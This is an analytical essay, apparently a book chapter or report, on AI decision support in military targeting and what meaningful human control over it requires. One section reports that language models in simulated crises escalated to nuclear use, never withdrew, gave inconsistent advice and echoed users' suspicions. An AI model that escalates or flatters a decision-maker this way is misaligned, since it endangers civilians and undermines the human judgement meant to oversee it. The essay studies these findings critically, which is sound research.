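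The platform then fuses its sources on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Fusion also helps with forgetting, and perhaps with the order effects that Adelman and Bresnick found in Patriot officers, because a program can weigh all the clues together. But the program can also count the same clue twice. Suppose one building in 100 is a command post, and an intercepted call and an informant's tip each multiply the odds by five. Together they raise the probability from 1% to about 20%. If the informant was only repeating what he had heard on that call, the probability should be about 5%.

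The next step is to nominate and rank targets. Software applies the same criteria to every candidate, which could counteract stereotypes, the pull of vivid memories and neglect of base rates. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an early example, an American surveillance program called Skynet. It reportedly analysed travel and call records from Pakistan's mobile-phone network and gave high scores to people who moved and communicated like couriers for terrorist groups. These scores were probably only part of how the United States chose its targets.

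Matching weapons to targets is closer to ordinary calculation. The user compares nearby aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm ranks them. This helps with slow arithmetic and poor memory under pressure. An officer who doubts the result can check much of the calculation herself, as she could with the old range calculators.

Finally, software can estimate civilian harm from likely population and blast effects. This can help correct narrow attention, since a commander focused on the enemy may give little thought to civilians nearby. Maven also marks no-strike zones, such as civilian infrastructure, with blue boxes. But models of civilian harm often leave out secondary explosions and the later effects of losing, say, a water supply, so even a precise estimate can be too low.

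### The advocates' case

Meerveld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* that decision support could improve every stage of military planning. They want the debate to compare the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines at each stage, instead of listing only the machine's risks. Their title implies that the choice to do without AI also needs defending. If tired staff regularly overlook schools that a program would have flagged, an army that refuses the program bears some responsibility when one is hit.

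The roboticist Ronald Arkin puts more weight on emotion. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it never has to shoot first out of fear, and that it doesn't become angry or vengeful. He also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", his term for a kind of confirmation bias that the captain of the Vincennes may have shown. Arkin claims only that robots might behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly. He cites an American survey of troops in Iraq in which 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect.

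Arkin was writing about autonomous weapons, and his argument weakens when a person still decides. The officer using the software may be afraid, and the software can correct for her fear only if its output changes her mind. The Aegis system had the airliner's altitude right, but the crew still shot it down. The point about scenario fulfilment does carry over, because a program could keep a possibility on the screen after everyone in the room has stopped considering it.

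The most persuasive proposals use AI to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, suggest software that warns of civilians who have just entered a target area, recognises protected symbols, and alerts the crew when they may be tracking the wrong object. A program to check the coordinates at Kunduz against the no-strike list would not have needed AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues also suggest using AI to warn civilians in danger, based on satellite images, and to estimate the damage an attack would do to a power plant.

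Advocates could make more of the fact that mistakes in these uses are usually less harmful. When software wrongly flags a warehouse as a clinic, it usually causes a delay, whereas wrongly flagging a clinic as a warehouse full of rockets may kill patients. A detector too unreliable to nominate targets could therefore still be good enough to interrupt an attack. The danger is that people come to treat the lack of a warning as proof that nobody is there.

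### Planners against programs

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning tools under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force reported that in the first trial, held in the summer, the tools made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second, participants planned how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

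Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* gives a more favorable account, in which the software was about as accurate as the people. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had errors. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of 300 options would be invalid, and it takes an expert to spot a subtle error.

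The third trial, in Las Vegas that autumn, produced the best published result for premise 2. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97%, and the AI tools could produce plans in under a minute.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and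 generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process.

Some of these caveats help the advocates' case. Premise 1 is about stress and unfamiliar problems, and a real war would involve both. The clean data and the choice of comparison are more serious concerns. The Air Force compared the best of several tools with typical human performance, but a fair test would also have reported the best human team and the average tool. Claude's example of a factor the tools had missed was weather, which entered the third trial only when human organisers announced an airfield closure or a delay.

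The trial also measured something narrower than premise 2. A valid plan can still direct an attack at the wrong building, and these tools were not choosing whom to attack on the basis of uncertain intelligence. The results also do not show how well people plan with the software's help. The operators did work with the tools, and Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that one called some outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point, but he gives no score for the plans they finished.

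### When most alarms are false

Detecting objects is closer to the officer's problem, but the published figures for Maven are older and less clear. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began at the end of 2017, Maven identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. In other tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. The software did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the jungle of the Philippines.

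Officials have since made stronger claims. In 2024 the director of the agency that runs Maven's image recognition said that its models met or exceeded human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking. He may be right about newer models. CSIS also reports great improvement and says that the platform can speed up decisions without making judgement worse, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, but this comparison doesn't show how often either cell was wrong. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point claims more modestly that algorithms can outdo people at finding objects on a large scale, though not necessarily in accuracy.

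Even a reliable accuracy figure would leave out how rare targets are. Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in a city and 100 of them are lawful targets. A detector finds 90% of the targets, which sounds good, and wrongly flags only 5% of the other vehicles. It raises 90 true alarms and, because there are 9,900 other vehicles, 495 false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%.$$

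The detector is still useful. If an analyst needs ten minutes per vehicle, checking all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, while checking only the 585 alarms takes about 98. She misses ten targets but saves 94% of the work. However, she has to treat each yellow box as a place to look, because if she assumes it marks a target, she will be wrong in more than five cases out of six.

The same detector's alarms are far more reliable where targets are common. If half of the 10,000 vehicles belong to an advancing armoured force, it raises 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are right. A commander who learned to trust its alarms on the front line would be badly misled by them in the city.

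A second detector with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would reduce the 585 alarms to 81 targets and about 25 other vehicles, so roughly 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if both detectors were trained on the same images, the second might mistake the same vans for targets and confirm most of the 495 false alarms.

### One mistake, many targets

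Shared errors are the main problem with consistency. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns of two hypothetical errors. A system might treat all civilian men as combatants because of bias in its training data, or treat every ambulance as a legitimate target after enemy fighters misuse one. A colleague with different blind spots may catch a tired analyst's mistake, but analysts who all rely on the same model may all receive the same wrong answer about the same kind of building.

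But a shared error is also easier to correct, once someone finds it, than a human failing such as fear, which no one can quickly remove from an entire army. In the second Air Force trial, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. When Maven's models performed poorly with snow and tanks early in the war in Ukraine, engineers gathered new images and retrained the models overnight.

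The reply works only if someone finds the error. In the trial, evaluators could find errors by examining the plans. After a real strike, the evidence may be under rubble, and the two sides may disagree for years about who was in the building. Klein and Kahneman's requirement of clear feedback therefore applies to software too, and consistency is most valuable where mistakes are found quickly.

### Prediction needs a purpose

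Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) raises a different objection, that AI makes prediction easier but a decision also requires judgement about which outcomes matter and how much. Prediction here means using known information to fill in what is missing. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do well where data is plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in some logistics, and badly in much of command and strategy.

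A small calculation separates the two parts. Let $p$ be the probability that a building is a command post, $B$ the value of destroying a real one, and $C$ the harm of destroying a home by mistake. If only these quantities mattered, attacking would make sense when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If an officer judges the harm of destroying the home ($C$) to be nine times the benefit of destroying the command post ($B$), she needs to be more than 90% sure that the building is a command post. If she weighs them equally, she needs to be just over 50% sure. Better software can improve the estimate of $p$, the probability that the building is a command post, but it cannot discover the right values for $B$ and $C$ by studying more images. The officer can't choose those values freely either, because the law requires her to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

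Defenders of the combined claim can accept all of this. Its two halves are compatible if the machine predicts and the person judges, and Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI makes people more important in war. But some of the judgement is built into the software. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, someone had to choose a setting that found 90% of the targets and flagged 5% of everything else. A stricter setting would have flagged fewer innocent vehicles but missed more targets. The officer sees the yellow box but may never learn who chose the setting or why.

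The goal can also be wrong, even when the predictions are good. Bateman and Manson discuss the temptation to measure success by targets struck. Manson gives the will to fight as an example of what such a count leaves out, and Russia failed to assess it properly before it invaded Ukraine. Lindsay also doubts that war offers the stable judgements and large amounts of data that AI relies on, and calls AI "an economic product of peace" (quoted by Schraagen in *Bounded Autonomy*).

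### How many deaths are excessive

Proportionality is the hardest case for dividing labour between prediction and judgement. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision support may turn a commander's legal and ethical judgement into a calculation. She sees this as part of a longer trend in which armed forces translate such judgements into blast radii, risk tables and casualty estimates.

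One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. The American military meant it to determine who should decide, not how many deaths the law allowed. But commanders could easily anchor on it. If the cutoff is 30 and the software predicts 12 deaths, 12 may seem low, even if the target is one man with a radio. The Pentagon had dropped the cutoff from its doctrine by 2018.

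The danger is older than AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States rated villages with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned signs such as enemy presence and government control into measures of progress. The statistics were innovative for their time, but they relied on subjective reports that people sometimes manipulated, and they gave a poor picture of life in the villages.

An estimate can still improve the decision. Without one, a commander may assume that a building is nearly empty because she wants it to be. An estimate of 12 deaths makes that assumption harder to maintain, and investigators can later compare it with the actual death toll. Dorsey grants that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations of the law. So decision support may correct a mistaken belief about how many people an attack will kill. Whether that number is excessive depends on the reason for the attack,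 and the commander has to answer for that judgment.

### More targets or better ones

Suppose a staff attacks ten buildings a day and 10% of the attacks, or one a day, are mistakes. New software halves the error rate but makes nominating targets so easy that the staff now attacks 100 buildings a day. Each decision is more reliable, but the number of mistaken attacks rises from one to five a day. Viveros Álvarez similarly argues that even a low error rate can endanger thousands of civilians if a system proposes targets at unprecedented speed.

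Advocates can answer that the number of attacks depends on commanders, not software. More attacks might also shorten a war, or replace inaccurate shelling that would have killed more people. And an army could use the time it saves to check each target more carefully. If 20 people can do work that once took 2,000, some of the other 1,980 could look for evidence that a building nominated as a target is a home.

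That would be the best use of the efficiency gain, but the technology doesn't ensure it. According to CSIS, the Pentagon complained that it could not strike the right targets quickly enough. An organisation that buys software to solve that problem will probably use much of the saved time to strike more targets. The wars in Gaza and Iran give some evidence of how armed forces use the time they save.

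### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models raise further doubts about consistency and restraint. In Maven, they let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language, and a former official at the agency that runs its image recognition says they can help people interpret an enemy's intentions and develop plans. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson notes that such models tend to agree with the questioner. A tool meant to correct confirmation bias could therefore reinforce it. For example, if an officer asks whether a building might be a command post, the answer could repeat her suspicion with more confidence than she had.

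Several researchers have placed language models in invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries and choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict.

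In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way or withdraw. These results are poor evidence that the models would show restraint. They are also limited evidence about real crises, because the models were playing a game in which nobody could die, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

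In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating such experts. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on the model and how the researchers set up the task. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When models simulated a discussion among the players, the debate was shallow and the players got along too well. A staff that wants someone to challenge the commander would gain little from such a discussion.

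Language models' advice can also be inconsistent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) asked five models for advice in their own words instead of offering a list of actions. Repeated runs of the same crisis could produce plans with almost nothing in common. The study then removed the randomness in how the models choose words and rephrased the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording the question could change the advice more than the randomness had.

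Two officers using such a model might therefore get different advice because they phrased the same question differently. Time pressure may also affect the advice. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Newer models may behave differently, and a simulated nuclear crisis is very different from choosing a munition for one building. But Arkin's point that machines feel no fear does not establish that their advice will stay the same under pressure.

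## What makes human control meaningful

If rewording a question can change a model's advice, a lot depends on the person who reads the answer. Premise 3 of the combined claim is that this person keeps meaningful control as long as she can approve or reject the software's recommendations. Whether that is true depends on what "meaningful" requires, which people have debated for more than a decade, mostly in relation to autonomous weapons.

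### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In April 2013 the group published a paper on the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what this promise covered, since someone who switches on a weapon and walks away has, in a sense, controlled it. The group wanted states to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

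Richard Moyes of Article 36 later explained the idea with two premises. The first is that most people think it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that they wouldn't call it control if someone pressed a "fire" button whenever a computer prompted them to, without understanding what was going on. The word "meaningful" excludes this second case. Article 36 was campaigning about weapons, but the second case also fairly describes decision support gone wrong.

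The phrase spread quickly once UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, probably helped by its vagueness, because states that disagreed about nearly everything else could endorse it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics and other experts, gave it more content that year. It proposed three minimum conditions for an attack:

- The commander or operator is fully aware of the situation in the target area and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
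- She takes an active mental part, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm may follow.
- She has a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These are roughly the understanding, time and means that the officer in the operations room needs. Taken literally, these requirements are very strict. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, objected in 2015 that people had fought with far less control long before concerns about AI. An artillery crew firing over a hill never sees the target, and nobody can call back a shell. A strict reading would rule out most twentieth-century artillery, so it doesn't help much in identifying what is wrong with a new machine.

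One reply is that several people can meet the conditions together. A forward observer watches the target, a commander deliberates, and the crew waits for the order. Armies work this way, but control then belongs to a group, whereas the committee's conditions describe a single commander or operator.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that suits groups better, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls her action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to people and machines acting together and arrived at two conditions.

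They call one condition tracking, which requires the whole arrangement of people, software and weapons to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A simple way to check is to imagine changing a morally important fact and ask whether the outcome would change. Suppose a family moved into the target building yesterday. The attack might stop because the officer notices children on the video, because the software flags them, or because a lawyer asks who lives there. If the attack would go ahead anyway, the arrangement doesn't track that reason against attacking, even if many people signed the order.

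Conversely, if the officer rephrases her question to a language model without changing its meaning, that should not change whether the building is attacked. The inconsistency that Shrivastava and colleagues measured would be a failure of tracking if nobody caught it before an attack.

The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designed it or uses it. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for the effects. An engineer who knows exactly how a program ranks buildings does not meet this condition if he has never thought of himself as part of an attack. Nor does a general who accepts full responsibility for the program but believes that it "just knows" where the enemy is.

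This account doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the attack at the last moment. People can exercise control earlier, through design, training and planning. Later proposals for extended control and certification develop this idea.

The requirement that a system track "relevant" reasons is weak because "relevant" is vague. A commander may want a headquarters destroyed tonight when the law requires her to wait until the neighbours have left. A system that followed her wishes perfectly would track the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which excludes simple obedience, but an engineer needs a list of them, and people disagree about what belongs on it. No one can test every item either. Trials may show that software responds to ambulances and school buses without showing how it will respond to a wedding tent.

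### Loops, blame and "appropriate" judgement

Soldiers and diplomats often describe control by a person's place in a loop. With a person in the loop, the system waits for her approval. With a person on the loop, it acts unless she stops it, and with a person out of the loop, it acts and she can't intervene. These terms cover when she can act but not what she knows, so Moyes's man with the button counts as in the loop.

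American doctrine still uses these terms. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the latest public edition is from 2018. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

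The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian account of the same report, it also tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Even if this is true of every strike, it doesn't settle premise 3.

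Legal responsibility is also a poor test. A court may hold a commander responsible for an attack she didn't understand because she should have understood it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The engineer who chose a detector's threshold may have influenced thousands of strikes, but is unlikely to be named in court. Responsibility might still encourage control, because someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to insist on more time to make it.

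The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same wording appeared in an earlier version. According to a congressional research report cited by E-International Relations (2022), it is deliberately flexible about what is appropriate for a given weapon or context. As a result, the directive doesn't explicitly ban AI systems from making decisions to use force.

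American diplomats gave a good argument for their wording in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. They wrote that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. Moyes had the same concern. But the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is enough, while the robot arms control committee set a minimum that a department could fail to meet.

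### An officer with ten seconds

Suppose the officer has ten seconds for each building. She is in the loop and has a reject button, but she doesn't have time to deliberate and knows only what the screen shows her about the target area, so her control doesn't meet the committee's conditions. If she responds by reflex, it also doesn't meet the American standard, at least as the diplomats explained it in 2018.

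Tracking is harder to judge, because it depends on what happened before the officer was shown the building. If staff watched the building for a week and a lawyer reviewed the file this morning, she only has to confirm that no bus has just pulled up outside. Ten seconds might be enough for that, and the whole arrangement could respond to most of the reasons that matter. If the software nominated the building a minute ago and nobody else has looked at it, the arrangement responds only to the reasons its designers anticipated. Tracing probably fails too, because the engineers know the program but not this building, and the officer doesn't know either well.

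Outsiders can't judge whether an officer's control was meaningful from the number of seconds the officer took to decide alone, though that is often the only number they have. They would also need to know what other people had checked, how recently, and whether the officer could see those checks.

Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, summarises a panel on these questions at an international summit on military AI in The Hague. Neil Davison of the ICRC asked there whether the law of war sets a speed limit. If lawful judgement takes at least $t$ minutes per target, an officer who works for $T$ minutes can properly approve no more than

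$$N = \frac{T}{t}$$

targets. With ten minutes each and an eight-hour shift, that is 48 buildings. If the software nominates 80, the force needs a second officer or has to leave 32 of them until tomorrow. The law doesn't state a value for $t$, and ten minutes is only an illustration. But anyone who believes that the law requires human judgement has to believe that $t$ is greater than zero, and therefore that there is some pace at which a single officer can't keep up lawfully.

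Better explanations don't remove the limit. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on the same panel, said that users who can't explain how a system reached its output may follow it blindly, but that an explanation can also be too long to consider in the time available. He suggested short explanations, and displays that show the advantages and drawbacks of several actions instead of only the highest-scoring one. An officer with ten seconds would struggle to read even those.

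### A commander who sets the limits beforehand

A commander is protecting a base in open desert from rockets. A rocket that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar six kilometres away will arrive in 20 seconds. He therefore sets an air-defence system to fire automatically, but only at objects above a certain speed, in one sector of the sky, for the next six hours. He has arranged for civil aircraft to stay away. An operator can switch the system off, but rarely in time to prevent a particular shot.

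Under the definition used here, this is an autonomous weapon, and nobody approves individual interceptions. The commander does not meet the committee's condition about deliberation if each interception is an attack, but he may well meet it if the attack is the whole six-hour activation, since he had all morning to think about that. Article 36's phrase "individual attacks" does not specify which reading applies, and much of the disagreement about such weapons seems to be about how much activity counts as one attack.

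The system tracks the relevant reasons fairly well as long as almost everything in that sector fast enough to trigger it is a rocket. An airliner that strays into the area is too slow. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, diving towards the base, might be fast enough, and then the pilot's presence would not affect what the system does. Tracing is easier to satisfy, provided the commander has trained on the system and knows about this weakness.

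He arguably has more control than the officer with ten seconds, although she approves each attack and he approves none. This is because he faces a narrow problem that he understood in advance. If he extends the same settings from six hours to six weeks, and from the desert to the edge of a city, he will know less about what the system may shoot at and so have less control, even though the machine hasn't changed. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar allowance. It generally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets.

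This makes it hard to use premise 3 as a general test. Approving each target isn't necessary for meaningful control if the commander has it, and isn't sufficient if the officer lacks it.

### An analyst with all afternoon

An analyst has several hours to study one building. She can reject it, send it back with questions or ask a colleague. But the software processes all the intelligence reports and shows her only those it classifies as relevant.

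Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has pointed out that control over what reaches a decision-maker is power over the decision. A small calculation shows how great this power can be. Suppose the building has a 10% chance of being a command post before anyone reads the reports. There are 20 independent reports. Ten contain signs that are twice as likely if it is a command post, and the other ten contain signs that are half as likely. Together they cancel out, so the correct figure is still 10%. The software was built to find threats, and it shows the analyst five reports that all point to a command post. If she treats these five as a fair sample, her new odds are

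$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{9},$$

which is a probability of 78%. She can spend all afternoon on them and make no mistake in her reasoning, and her answer will still be nearly eight times too high.

The committee's conditions don't easily catch this problem. She has the time and the means, and because she can't tell that she lacks full awareness, she would probably tick all three boxes on a checklist. Tracking identifies the problem better. If one of the 15 hidden reports records that the building is now a clinic, that fact can't change the outcome, because it never reaches the person who would act on it.

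Human staffs filter information too. No commander reads every report, and an ambitious intelligence officer can mislead a general at least as badly as a program can. If filtering were enough to destroy control, no senior commander would ever have had any. Control seems to depend on whether the analyst can get past the filter. With only the five reports and a reject button, she is in roughly the same position as the officer with ten seconds. She is much better placed if she knows that the software favours signs of threat, can open the other 15 reports, and has a source that doesn't depend on the same program. Davison recommended this kind of cross-checking, as well as testing a system so that users know its limits well enough to challenge it.

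What the software sends its user also matters. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, told the panel that when a program detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through people who can catch errors. When a program recommends actions, far fewer people can catch an error before it has an effect.

The article in E-International Relations argues more generally that decisions are the outputs of processes, and that looking for the moment of decision hides much of what shapes them. It compares this to a recipe, where using chilli instead of nutmeg changes the dinner no matter who serves it.

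Its military example is the "decision point", a moment when planners expect a commander to make an important choice. US Army and Marine Corps staffs list these points in a table, with criteria for recognising each one and the actions prepared for it. For instance, if an enemy brigade crosses the river, the commander may send in the reserve. In battle it can be hard to tell whether a criterion has been met, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the commander about it. Software that makes this assessment determines when the commander faces the choice. Because the plan already pairs the criterion with an action, the software also partly makes the choice.

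The argument shows that looking only at the moment of approval, as premise 3 does, can miss the point at which someone gained or lost control. But it goes too far if it treats every influence on a decision as a loss of control, because maps and weather forecasts influence decisions too. A commander who wrote the table herself and knows how the software judges a river crossing has shaped the process at least as much as the software has.

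### Rules for weapons, and software that only advises

Most official rules apply to autonomous weapons. They usually don't cover decision-support software, because a person has to approve the target. A manufacturer could therefore keep a system from being classed as an autonomous weapon by adding an approve button, even if the person pressing it had no understanding of what they were approving.

Directive 3000.09 covers some kinds of advice, since it also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that find targets, point them out to an operator or rank them. But the directive is about weapon systems. If the officer's map program recommends a building and she then orders an aircraft to bomb it, the program isn't obviously part of any weapon.

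CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition is out of date. It says people still read the definition as if it were about drones and munitions, while the software that commands them increasingly selects the targets. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. The change matters more now that the Pentagon has made Maven a formal programme, in March 2026. But the extended definition would still leave out the officer's software, because she has to approve the strike. CSIS is mainly concerned with systems that will soon act without an operator, and it wants the United States to build them faster.

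Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke on the panel in The Hague, doubts that meaningful human control is the right concept for decision support. It assumes that the person is above the machine and judges independently of it, but in practice nobody can separate the person's influence from the machine's. It also encourages a yes-or-no answer, as if a designer could ensure lasting control by meeting a few conditions. She pointed out that a user with one hour will work with the same system quite differently from a user with five.

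Davison defended meaningful human control as an anchor for legal and ethical duties. He said a program can detect that a man is carrying a weapon, but this is only a technical proxy for the legal judgement that attacking him is lawful. If a military already treats any armed man of a certain age in a certain area as a target, a program can learn and repeat this unlawful practice.

Both seem right. Klonowska's criticism counts heavily against the simplest form of premise 3, which treats the power to say no as enough. It counts less against a definition that requires understanding, if understanding includes knowing how the software has shaped what one sees. The analyst would find that condition much harder to meet than simply having plenty of time.

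### What governments require in late 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. A working draft the group discussed in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the American word, with "control", the campaigners' word, and "context-appropriate" can weaken both.

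The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

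The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, the month before, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Even a strong treaty would probably not change much for the officer, because the talks are about autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The treaty wouldn't cover software that recommends a building as a target to someone who approves it, unless states decided that a merely formal approval doesn't count as human intervention.

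On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The latest confirmed version is from January 2023.

Some members of Congress have tried to close the gap for software that advises. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would guard against friendly fire on American troops, and listed targeting recommendations alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as possible causes. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Of the proposals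 to widen the directive, this one comes closest to covering the software that advises officers. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change".

A contract dispute has also centred on autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons wouldn't, by its terms, stop a model from recommending a target to an officer.

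Trump's memorandum does apply to decision support, because it requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The robot arms control committee asked for more. An officer could meet the memorandum's definition by learning after a strike that it had hit a clinic, then having an engineer adjust the software. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, resembles tracking, except that the definition doesn't require the objectives to be good.

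The Pentagon also has six tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which apply to decision-support tools as well as weapons. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The review's director said the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

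The most relevant international commitment is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It applies to military AI in general, which the State Department has said includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much time an officer should have or what she must be able to see before approving a target.

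## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

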